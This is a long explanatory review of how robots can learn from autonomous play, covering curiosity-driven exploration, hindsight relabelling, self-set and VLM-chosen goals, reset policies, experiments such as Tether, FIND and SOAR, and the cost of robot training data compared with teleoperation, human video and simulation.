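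The saving of 6 million steps is relative to another form of curiosity, so it doesn't measure how much curiosity itself helps. The score also measured how well the model could reproduce images, mostly of an arm in an empty scene, not whether the arm could do anything useful. But when the researchers added objects, DySCOVER moved them more. The largest movement in each round of data collection averaged 17.9 cm, compared with 12.2 cm for the simpler method.

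Savings of this size could turn two weeks of practice into one for a short skill, but they help much less with long sequences. Doubling a robot's speed cuts the 20-choice chore from 121 days to 61, the same as removing one of the 20 choices. To make long chores practical, curiosity would have to save proportionally more time as the chores got longer, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

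### Hours of practice on real robots

Wu and colleagues give the best evidence that learning on a real robot doesn't have to take months. They ran Dreamer, the program that trains a policy inside a learned world model, on four robots without a simulator or demonstrations. A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and was walking after about an hour. When the researchers then pushed it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up quickly.

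Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins using camera images. After 8 hours, one was moving 2.5 balls a minute, approaching the speed of people controlling the same arm with a joystick. After 10 hours, the other was moving a soft object 3.1 times a minute. On the first arm, two standard learning programs that didn't use world models never got past picking up a ball and dropping it straight back into the same bin.

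These robots were practising assigned tasks rather than playing, and their rewards gave them the kind of feedback that makes sequences easier to learn. The walking robot was rewarded for being upright, then for the positions of its hips, shoulders and knees, and finally for its forward speed. Each reward counted only when the robot was doing well enough on the earlier ones. The arm with the balls got 1 point for grasping a ball and 10 for dropping it in the other bin, and lost 1 point for dropping it in the bin it came from.

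The researchers also simplified the arm's choices. It could move up and down only while holding something, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. Even so, the arm made little progress for the first two hours because it rarely earned a reward. Without the point for grasping, it would probably have taken much longer.

### What is left of the objection

The objection that unguided exploration is too slow is mostly wrong for short contact skills. Real robots have learned to push and grasp from their own practice in hours to months, and engineers have several ways to make robots touch objects often. Reaching high reliability is slow, though. The Google arms still failed on a fifth of their grasps after 800,000 attempts.

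The objection still holds for long sequences, though random guessing is the worst case. A playing robot can do better if it starts with some skills. The Princeton arm's policy had such skills, though they came from demonstrations. It could already pick up a carrot, so one instruction replaced a long series of small movements. If skills like this reduce a chore from 20 two-way choices to five, guessing takes about 32 tries instead of a million.

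A world model could also reduce the problem, because it doesn't require a recording of the whole chore. A robot that has opened a drawer in one session and dropped a towel into an open drawer in another could, in principle, plan to do both in order. This works only if the model's errors stay small over the whole plan and play has covered every step. Play can miss steps that become possible only after many others. A robot that has never unlocked a box has no data about handling what is inside, and it may never get any unless something guides it to unlock the box.

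## Whether play can be directed

Getting a playing robot to open a locked box involves two problems. While the robot plays, something has to steer it towards the lock. Later, when a person asks it to open the box, it has to learn that skill from recordings of mostly unrelated activity. These problems are separate because a robot might turn the key by chance during play but be unable to do it on request, or it might be able to repeat anything it has done but never have touched the key.

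### Turning old recordings into skills

Suppose a robot tries to push a block to the left edge of a table, but the block ends up in the right-hand corner. The recording still shows how to push a block to that corner. *Relabelling* treats whatever state the robot reached as the intended goal, so the failed attempt can be used as a successful example of reaching that state.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this idea to train policies that receive a goal $g$ along with the current state. For each recorded step, they added copies with a different goal:

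$$(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g) \;\longrightarrow\; (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g'), \qquad g' = s_{t'} \text{ for some later time } t'$$

The copies are valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. The same push would have sent the block into the corner whatever the robot's goal was.

The first test of relabelling was a puzzle with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the program gets no credit until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, too many to find the target by guessing. A standard learning program solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches, and the same program with relabelling solved it with 50.

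Next they simulated a robot arm that had to push a box, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The arm was rewarded only for getting the object to the target. The program failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. For lifting, half the practice runs began with the box already in the gripper, though the team later found a way to avoid this. On a real arm, the lifting policy worked in two of five trials. After the team retrained it in simulation with errors of about a centimetre added to its observations, it worked in all five.

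Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several versions of a more obvious approach, rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target, but none of them solved any of the tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push could reduce its reward.

Recent methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelling. But as *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out, relabelling still relies on random exploration to reach the goals that matter. If a robot has never turned the key, relabelling its attempts will not produce an example of turning it. A NIPS reviewer of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) worried that the method would rarely apply without a great deal of insight into the task, because someone has to identify the useful intermediate goals.

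### Requesting skills learned from human play

Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, applied relabelling to human play data. A person in virtual reality steered a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons, doing whatever seemed interesting. The researchers then cut out random stretches of about a second, treated the last moment of each as the goal $s_g$, and trained a policy to reproduce the actions that led there:

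$$L = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of steps in the stretch. Nobody had to label what the person was doing. A user requests a skill by showing the policy the desired result, such as an open drawer.

For comparison, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, about 90 minutes in total, and trained a separate policy for each task. These policies succeeded 70.3% of the time on average. A single policy trained on play succeeded 85.5% of the time, and 71.8% when trained on only 30 minutes of play. All these policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images.

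Play's wider coverage probably explains much of the difference. In 90 minutes, play reached 4.2 times as many distinct arrangements of the objects as the demonstrations, and 14.4 times as many as random movement. The play-trained policy also tried again after mistakes. In one run it knocked the block over and then picked it up from where it lay. Play includes people dropping things and picking them up again, but engineers would normally discard a demonstration in which that happened. The data may not account for the whole gap, because the play-trained policy also had an extra network for choosing between ways of reaching the same goal, and that network improved results on its own.

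Lynch and colleagues tested the policy only at the desk where the play took place. They also assume that the play isn't too lopsided, because imitation copies how often people use a method regardless of how well it works. Suppose a person throws a carrot towards a bowl 90 times and places it there ten times. If 10% of throws go in and placing always works, the recordings contain nine successful throws and ten successful placements. Relabelling turns the other 81 throws into examples of getting a carrot onto the table. A policy that imitates the examples of "carrot in bowl" will therefore throw 47% of the time and succeed in only 57% of its attempts, although it could succeed every time by placing the carrot. Andrychowicz and colleagues' method relabels attempts but also keeps each one under its original goal, so missed throws at the bowl would still count against throwing.

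Human play requires an operator, but a robot can add to it. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) trained a policy to copy human play, let it generate more play by itself, and then trained a goal-reaching policy on both the human and the robot play. The extra robot play made the goal-reaching policy substantially better.

### Goals a robot sets itself

Relabelling works on whatever the robot has done, but a second program can steer what it does by setting it challenges. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system with two policies, Alice and Bob, each controlling its own copy of a simulated arm and table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed time. Bob starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce the one Alice left. Alice gets 5 points if Bob fails, so training pushes it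 towards arrangements that Bob can't reproduce yet.

Alice can't set an impossible goal, because it has to reach the goal first. When Bob fails, the researchers relabel Alice's recording as a demonstration, and Bob learns from it. They discard the recording if Bob succeeds, since Alice may have reached the goal by accident or by a roundabout route. Without these demonstrations, Bob failed every test task.

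The researchers tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks. Bob learned to do all four without training on them specifically. Policies trained directly on these tasks never learned to lift or stack, even with carefully designed lessons that gradually became harder. Alice also found arrangements the researchers had not planned for, such as a tower that the arm kept balanced with one of its joints. A larger version handled up to ten objects and could do parts of tasks such as setting a table, though it struggled to stack more than three blocks in the right order.

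All of this happened in simulation. Plappert and colleagues explain that Bob has to start exactly where Alice started, so on a real table someone would have to put every object back before each of Bob's turns.

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement. Its system, LEXA, also trains two policies. The *explorer* looks for situations where its predictive models disagree, as in Plan2Explore. The *achiever* picks random images from everything the robot has seen and practises getting back to them. Both policies train mostly inside the world model, which can generate new attempts at any goal, so LEXA doesn't need relabelling. A user can then request a skill by supplying a picture of the result.

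The achiever needs some measure of how close it is to the picture. Comparing the images directly works when the picture shows only the robot's own body. In a kitchen, though, an arm in the right pose beside a kettle in the wrong place looks almost right. Mendonca and colleagues therefore also tried estimating how many time steps it would take to get from one image to the other. Moving the arm takes few steps and moving the kettle takes many, so this measure gives the kettle more weight. The table shows how often each version reached the test goals, all in simulation:

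| Environment | Best of four other methods | LEXA, comparing images | LEXA, estimating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.2% | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 35.4% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 22.5% | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Poses of a two-legged robot | 40.0% | 73.1% | 36.7% |

LEXA still failed at most of the kitchen goals. It also picks its practice goals at random from past experience, and most of them don't lead to anything new. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) instead picks goals for what the robot could explore after reaching them, which is closer to what the locked box requires.

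### Goals from a language model

None of these programs contains information about which goals people care about, so a robot could spend a night learning to balance a block on its elbow when its owner wants the table cleared. Vision-language models encode a good deal about what people do with drawers and towels, which is why the Princeton team used one to write the instructions for its robot arm.

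Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, used one to improve a policy on five real robot arms. Their system is called SOAR. They had hoped that the VLM could look at a table and propose tasks freely, but it made suggestions such as opening a microwave that the arm couldn't reach. They therefore wrote a list of tasks, and the VLM only had to identify which of them were possible at the moment. From those, the system chose the task with the highest value of

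$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the robot has tried task $i$ and $N$ is the total for all the tasks currently possible. Since $N$ is the same for every option, this simply picks the task the robot has tried least.

An image-editing model then turned the instruction into a picture of the next stage, such as the gripper around a carrot. The policy worked towards each picture for 20 steps before getting a new one, and attempted five in all. The VLM then judged from the last camera image whether the task had succeeded. The researchers retrained the policy on the attempts that passed, with relabelled goals. An earlier system, AutoRT, had also used language models to propose tasks, but Zhou and colleagues note that it only collected data and had no way of improving the policy.

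After about 120 robot-hours of practice in ten scenes, average success had risen from 28% to 57%. For this comparison, the researchers retrained a separate policy for each scene. They also compared SOAR with a policy that took the written instruction directly, without any pictures. These are the averages for six tasks in three of the scenes:

| Training data | SOAR | Policy given the instruction directly |
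|---|---|---|
| Earlier demonstrations only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus practice in the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus practice in all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues credit relabelling for much of SOAR's advantage. Suppose the robot fails to open a drawer and the VLM wrongly marks the attempt as a success. A policy trained on the instruction learns that this is how to open a drawer. A policy trained with relabelling correctly learns that these movements lead to a closed drawer with a gripper beside it. The VLM's mistakes can still let useless attempts into the training data, but relabelling prevents those attempts from being paired with false goals.

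### Practising the weakest skill

Trying every task equally often wastes time on tasks the robot has already mastered. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system, FIND, that spends more time on the tasks the robot does badly. They tested it on a real Franka arm with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand to hang it on. The eight tasks form four pairs, and the tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer, much like the paired chores in Tether. They first fine-tuned the arm's policy, pi-0.5 (the VLA that the Princeton team used), on 50 demonstrations of each task.

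The loop runs as follows:

1. A VLM looks at the table and identifies which of the eight tasks are possible. A robot can't open a drawer that is already open.
2. The system picks one of those tasks at random, with higher odds for the ones that have been going badly.
3. The arm attempts the task.
4. The VLM compares an image from before the attempt with one from after it and decides whether the task succeeded.
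5. The result updates the task's success rate and serves as the reward for training. The next round starts from wherever the objects ended up.

In step 2, the probability of choosing task $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \text{ possible}} w_j}, \qquad w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps mastered tasks from disappearing altogether. If three tasks are possible and their success rates are 90%, 60% and 30%, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The robot will choose them about 8%, 33% and 58% of the time.

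Fang and colleagues left the VLA frozen and trained a small second network to correct it. If the VLA outputs the action $a_{\text{VLA}}$, the corrected action is

$$a = a_{\text{VLA}} + \alpha\,\Delta a$$

where $\Delta a$ is the correction and $\alpha$ limits its size. A group of ten further networks estimates how well each version would turn out. The arm uses the correction only if they predict a clear enough improvement, and otherwise does what the VLA would have done anyway.

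Average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged 20 attempts at each task in each of five training runs. The VLM's own running score ended close to theirs, at 70.4%. In a separate check, the VLM had judged 100 pairs of images without a mistake and correctly identified the possible tasks in 96 of 100 scenes. The arm improved much less when the researchers removed either the preference for weak tasks or the check on corrections.

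In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and people had to step in 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the arm had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had wedged objects together, and in two something was out of reach. With FIND, people don't have to reset the table after every attempt, but in this run someone still had to stay nearby to help.

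The weighting rule has a weakness similar to the noisy television problem. A task the robot can never do has a success rate of zero, so it keeps the highest possible weight however long the robot practises. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the VLA already has some ability at every task on the list. Weighting tasks by how fast the robot is improving would be safer for a longer list that nobody had checked.

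### An agent with no task at all

At the other extreme, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave a language model a body and no task. They connected Claude Code, a program that normally writes software, to a figure on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position of every object as text and could move, jump, pick things up, place them and throw them. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue. The island reset every hour, but the agent could keep notes. Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each.

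The agents built towers, climbed hills and laid out patterns on the ground. One spelled its name in cubes, then invented versions of basketball and bowling. Some ran recognisable experiments. An agent that had reached a surprisingly high ledge removed one of the blocks it had climbed on and tried the same jump again, to find out how high it could climb. Another noticed that blocks flew further when it threw them while jumping. It guessed that a block inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw made while falling would be weaker, and confirmed this.

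The researchers then gave these agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new copies that had no notes. In one task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects to the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. In another, eight of the 13 experienced agents and two of the 13 new ones built more than two five-block towers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

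About half of the agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers who designed the island did not know was possible. When the researchers deleted every mention of the technique from one agent's notes, that agent needed 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point. The model's weights never changed, so the agents must have kept what they learned in their notes.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent wrote that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller after the researchers deleted this belief. According to the project's web page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, an agent's false belief about placing blocks cut the number of towers it built to about a tenth. An agent that believes a method doesn't work has little reason to try it again, so the error can last indefinitely.

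These results only partly apply to robots. An agent that can call a "pick up" command never has to learn how to grip, and its simulated world is much simpler than a table with a towel on it. The agents were also partly directed, since they were given a file describing them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Still, the experiment suggests that a language model can choose worthwhile things to try without a list of tasks. SOAR's VLM couldn't do this two years earlier, though it had the harder job of judging what a real arm could reach.

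### What direction leaves out

A fixed list of tasks limits what a robot can discover. However long FIND's arm practised, it could learn that a cube slides down a tilted drawer front only if this happened by accident during one of its eight tasks. The people who stepped in 30 times also limited what it could learn. Fang and colleagues say that the arm got stuck mainly when objects landed in positions that its training data barely covered. The arm most needed experience with those positions, and it lost a chance to get some each time a person put the object back.

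SOAR also loses information by retraining only on attempts that the VLM judged successful. This is reasonable for improving a policy, but training a world model on the same selection would bring back the success bias that robot play was supposed to fix. The full SOAR dataset of more than 30,000 attempts includes the failures, so that information is still available.

Letting a language model choose what to do removes the need for the list, but the model's habits still shape its choices. For the second half of its run, the agent that invented bowling mostly arranged the cubes into a new pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and the constellation Orion. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never went onto a raised platform. People write about figures like these, but hardly anyone writes about closing a gripper a centimetre to the left of a carrot,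 though a world model may learn more from that than from a tenth successful grasp. The habits also depend on the model. Cloos and colleagues had another language model score how playful the agents were, and agents built on the largest of three Claude models scored about five times as high as those built on the smallest.

Habits seem less restrictive than a list, since the agents found a throw that nobody had planned. Engineers can also counteract habits by varying the wording of instructions, as the Princeton team did, or by adding small random changes to any task a language model proposes.

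### When practice stops being exploration

If exploration means choosing actions for what they will reveal, FIND is mostly practice. It picks a task because the arm does it badly, whether or not anyone knows why, and it measures progress by success at the same eight tasks. If the arm mastered all eight, FIND would keep repeating them with equal probability, whereas a robot that looked for disagreement between its predictive models would move on to something else.

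SOAR is a little closer to exploration because it favours the tasks it has tried least, but it can only choose from the tasks on its list. Alice explores more freely because it can set any goal it can reach, and it gets no extra reward for goals that Bob has already mastered. LEXA's explorer doesn't have to succeed at anything.

Which of these is best depends on what the data is for. If a factory needs an arm to hang mugs, it makes sense for the arm to practise its weakest step. A general world model needs data on events that no task list mentions. SOAR and FIND show that directed play can improve chosen skills, but neither trained a world model, so they don't show that it teaches a robot more about how objects behave.

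A robot can both explore and practise. LEXA alternates between the two, with equal numbers of episodes for each, and a real arm could divide its nights the same way. The right split probably changes over time. A new robot that can barely grasp needs practice first, but once it has mastered its list, it learns little by going through it again.

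## Whether play is cheap

The cost of play depends on much more than who controls the arm. A robot that practises overnight saves money only if nobody has to stay up with it. FIND's arm needed help 30 times in six hours, so someone would have had to stay.

### What an hour of robot data costs

Collecting robot data has five main costs: the time a person spends controlling the robot, the hardware, wear, resets, and checking the results. Autonomy removes the cost of the person's control time and spreads the cost of the hardware over more hours. But it adds wear, and it saves money on resets and checking only if a program can do those jobs too.

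In *REVOLVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much human time it took to collect demonstrations on a real robot arm for four tasks, including pouring water and ringing a bell. Collecting 400 demonstrations by teleoperation took a person 8.89 hours, or 80 seconds each, including resets. A program that planned the movements using a depth camera and then put the objects back cut the person's time to half an hour. This wasn't play, because the program followed a fixed routine for each task, but it shows how much of the person's time goes to steering the arm and resetting the objects. The half hour covers the 400 trials but not the work of building the routines, which a language model drafted and people refined.

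*AoE* (2026) puts the equipment for one teleoperator at more than $50,000. If a $50,000 set-up lasts three years, an operator who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would use it for 6,000 hours, at $8.33 an hour. A robot that plays for 20 hours every day would use it for 21,900 hours, at $2.28 an hour.

That saving depends on the robot surviving the extra use. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, built a four-fingered hand that could handle objects for over 100 hours without breaking, and describe earlier robot hands as much more fragile. At 20 hours a day, 100 hours is five days. An arm with a simple gripper should last longer, but someone still has to maintain it.

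How much checking the data needs depends on its use. Training a policy to imitate successful attempts requires identifying which attempts succeeded. A world model can be trained on failures too, because a recording of a dropped carrot is as valid as any other. Both uses require a way to detect faults in the recordings themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, lists frozen sensors, drifting clocks and failed resets among the faults that can leave a robot collecting useless data for hours.

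### Why resets are the main obstacle

If a carrot rolls off the table while a person is teleoperating the robot, the person picks it up, but a robot working alone may then have nothing to practise with until morning. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) argues that the bottleneck for many real tasks is that data collection stops completely while the robot waits for someone to reset it, rather than that collection is slow.

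Even a low failure rate can stop a robot from playing through the night. Suppose an arm makes an attempt every 48 seconds, or 600 in an eight-hour night, and 1% of its attempts leave the objects in a state it can't recover from. On average, it will get stuck after about 80 minutes. Its chance of lasting the night is $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%. To have an even chance, it could get stuck on no more than about one attempt in 870.

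Some tasks need almost no resetting. Early grasping robots, for example, could drop whatever they picked up back into the bin. *Physical AI* (2026), a separate survey with the same short title, describes how seven robot arms in the QT-Opt project made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours.

Most household tasks are harder to reset, according to *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024). The team looked for a useful task that a real robot could practise alone. They considered laundry first, but clothes can start in too many positions, so they tried folding a single sock. Even after learning from 700 hand-labelled attempts and 200 demonstrations, a network trained to recognise a folded sock got 10% to 20% of cases wrong.

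They next tried hanging an oven mitt on a hook. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it that the robot could pull. Then the robot's success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day, although its policy hadn't changed. It recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours, so the researchers suspect that handling had slowly bent the mitt out of shape. In the end they chose rigid objects: a roll of tape to hang on a hook and a plastic nut to put on a peg.

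### Learning to undo

Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other tries to return everything to its starting state. The second policy also learns to estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which measures how well a reset would go if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability that the reset will work. The program allows an action only if

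$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

and otherwise hands control to the reset policy before the action happens. A higher threshold $Q_{\min}$ makes the robot more cautious.

All the tests were in simulation. On a puck-pushing task, the method eventually did as well as ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. With a cheetah-like figure running near a cliff, it used about a tenth as many resets and learned to run better. The method still needs some manual resets because its estimates are unreliable early in training. It also can't help with irreversible tasks, such as slicing a carrot.

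Resets also help a robot that isn't stuck. In another test, the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. Without a reset policy, an agent that caught the ball kept it there and collected the reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below. The agent with a reset policy kept taking the ball out and trying again.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the single undo policy with a set of tasks that lead into one another. Their real robot hand had to turn an object around in its palm. If the hand dropped the object, its next tasks were to push it back to the middle of the table, pick it up, and flip it into the palm. The hand was learning each of these skills anyway, so time spent on resets was also practice. The system trained for over 60 hours without human intervention. People had supplied a chart showing which task should follow each situation, and a separate reward for each task.

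In *RoboClaw*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired each of a real two-armed robot's skills with its reverse, such as putting a tube of make-up in a drawer and taking it out again. They deliberately made the reverse tasks easier, but these still succeeded only 36 to 43 times in 50. Collecting the same amount of data by hand took 2.16 times as much human time. A failed grasp that leaves a bottle standing requires only another try, but one that knocks it over can require a person to step in, at least until the robot has learned how to recover.

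Newer systems try to reduce the work of building resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset programs, including one that pulls a graphics card out of its slot and carries it back to a starting position. *RADAR* (2026) has a VLM plan each reset as the reverse of the task it has just generated. If these methods work reliably on new tasks, they could remove much of the set-up work that figures like REVOLVE's half hour don't include.

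### Twenty-six hours with a minute of help

Tether provides the best evidence that play with real objects can take very little human time. In *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a real Franka arm ten demonstrations of each of six chores. The arm moved a toy pineapple between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and moved the bowl between the table and the shelf. Even when the arm failed at a chore, the objects usually ended up where at least one of the six was possible.

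Ten demonstrations are too few to train most networks from scratch, so Tether adapts the recorded movements to each new scene:

1. For each demonstration, it stores the opening images from two cameras, the arm's movements, and the places where the gripper opened or closed.
2. In a new scene, an image-matching network finds the points that correspond to those places. Two camera views are enough to work out where each point is in three dimensions.
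3. The program picks the demonstration whose points have moved the least.
4. It bends the recorded movement so that it passes through the new points.

In step 4, the program shifts each recorded position $a$ by

$$d_a = (1-\alpha)\,d_t + \alpha\,d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ and $d_{t+1}$ are the distances and directions by which the points before and after it have moved, and $\alpha$ is how far along the path between them the position lies. Suppose the pineapple is 10 cm further left than in the demonstration and the bowl is in the same place. The path shifts by 10 cm at the grasp, by 5 cm halfway to the bowl, and not at all where the gripper lets go.

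The method also works with some unfamiliar objects. After demonstrations with a pineapple, the arm put a strawberry a quarter of the pineapple's size into the bowl nine times in ten. It inserted a pod into a coffee machine only four times in ten. Tether plans the whole movement from the opening images, so it can't correct a mistake partway through.

During play, a program favours the chores with the fewest successes so far. Given the current scene, a VLM plans the steps that would make the chosen chore possible, such as taking the pineapple out of the bowl so that the arm can practise putting it in. The arm attempts the first step, and the VLM judges the result from before-and-after images, as in FIND. Then the cycle starts again.

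Over four sessions totalling about 26 hours, the arm made 1,946 attempts, of which 1,085 succeeded, an average of one success every 86 seconds. People stepped in five times, for about a minute altogether. Four of those times, the bowl had landed upside down, which one arm can rarely fix. Twice, though, the arm turned an overturned bowl upright by chance when it squeezed the bowl against the shelf.

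The researchers later checked every attempt by hand and found that 98.4% of those a recent vision-language model (VLM) marked as successful had succeeded. The VLM missed about a tenth of the real successes, which wastes some data but does less harm than training on failures labelled as successes.

Liu and colleagues measured 80 seconds per demonstration. At that pace, a person would need about 24 hours to record 1,085 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that play produced successes about as fast as an operator would have. Play required much less human time, about 80 minutes for the original 60 demonstrations at the same pace, plus the minute of help. This excludes the time spent choosing the chores, calibrating the cameras, and putting barriers around the workspace, as well as any time someone spent watching for an upturned bowl.

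### Whether the data is as good

Data that is easy to collect is an advantage only if a robot can learn as much from it as from human demonstrations. For each chore, Liang and colleagues trained one diffusion policy on the successful recordings from play and another on the same number of human demonstrations, between 141 and 202 per chore. The policies trained on play did about as well, and slightly better on average. Most eventually succeeded nearly every time. With ten trials per task, a small difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the robot's data was worse.

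The researchers suggest two reasons. Play scattered the objects more widely than people do when they reset a scene by hand. Every movement was also a variation on a few demonstrations, so the recordings were more consistent and the networks had less to learn.

The play data also improved pi-0, a VLA that had already learned from many other robot recordings, but only when there was enough of it. The table gives success rates on the real arm, over ten trials each:

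| Training of pi-0 | Pineapple from shelf | Pineapple to bowl | Bowl to shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 human demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 successes from play | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 successes from play | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| All successes from play | 70% | 80% | 40% |

With 100 successes, the policy was still worse at both pineapple chores than it had been before the extra training, so adding a small amount of such data can make a policy worse.

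Mirchandani and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained policies on human demonstrations, let them practise, added the successful attempts to the data and trained again. Across two real tasks and five simulated ones, this usually raised success rates by only about 10%, and the gains soon levelled off. Adding a few more human demonstrations typically helped more than adding even ten times as much of the robot's own data.

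The difference may come from how the robots practised. Mirchandani and colleagues' policies repeated one task at a time, so their successes came mostly from situations they could already handle. In Tether, each chore changed the scene for the others, and the movement-bending method could cope with situations where ordinary policies failed. Liang and colleagues tested the policies trained on human demonstrations in situations that had come up during play, such as a tilted bowl, and those policies did worse than Tether on every chore. Mirchandani and colleagues also trained every policy from scratch and note that practice on several tasks, or with pretrained models, might work better.

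Both experiments mainly measured how much successful attempts improved a policy. Tether did not use its 861 failed attempts, although a world model could have learned from them without further data collection.

### What the alternatives cost

Play also competes with other sources of data, several of which have grown quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in one year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Teleoperation needs an operator for every hour of data, but wages can be low. 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a Chinese report on the people who record data for robots, describes pay of 120 yuan a day, or roughly $17.

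A person can also record movements without a robot, by holding a gripper with a camera attached. *AoE* puts the equipment cost at $300 to $800 for these grippers, and over $2,000 for wearable devices such as motion-capture gloves. A person can carry a gripper into a real kitchen, which is much harder with a robot arm.

Filming people at work is cheaper still. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a garment worker who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on her head while she sews. Data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. The retailer JD plans to gather 10 million hours of video in two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. According to 虎嗅网, which published the article, a company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot had produced over a million hours of data by August 2026.

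Raw video has to be processed before it can be used for training, though. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour costs about 100 yuan to film and another 500 to 700 to prepare. That is more than the selling prices 易 reports, so buyers of the cheaper footage may have to process it further. A playing robot avoids part of this expense because it logs its own movements.

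Video of people helps robots learn. 易 reports that Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on over 400,000 hours of it, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. In Nvidia's EgoScale project, a model's predictions of human movements improved steadily as the training data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. But EgoScale also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, and trained further on robot data.

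Simulation can remove most of the physical work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that were trained entirely in simulation and then ran for hours on real robots. However, engineers first have to reproduce the task in simulation, which World Labs does by recording the robot, the objects and demonstrations. The company gives no price for that step. For a task that many robots will repeat, simulation could easily be cheaper than play. Play has the advantage when nobody knows the friction or stiffness well enough to simulate them.

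### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives the best-known argument that robots can't collect enough data this way. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time contained about one year of recordings.

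If robots need as many hours, play won't close the gap soon. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 24}{1{,}000 \times 20} = 120 \text{ years.}$$

A hundred thousand robots would take a little over a year, but at $50,000 each they would cost $5 billion.

The figure of 100,000 years is roughly right as a measure of reading time. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, which would take 119,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleep.

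But reading time is a strange way to measure robot data. A person reads about 19,000 tokens in an hour. A camera that takes 15 pictures a second records 54,000 pictures in an hour, or 13.8 million tokens if a model turns each picture into 256 tokens. By this count, 165 years of robot recordings would match the text, and the thousand robots could collect them in about ten weeks. This estimate errs the other way and makes the gap look too small, because most pictures of a carrot on a table are nearly identical to the one before. The size of the gap depends almost entirely on how much new information an hour of recording contains.

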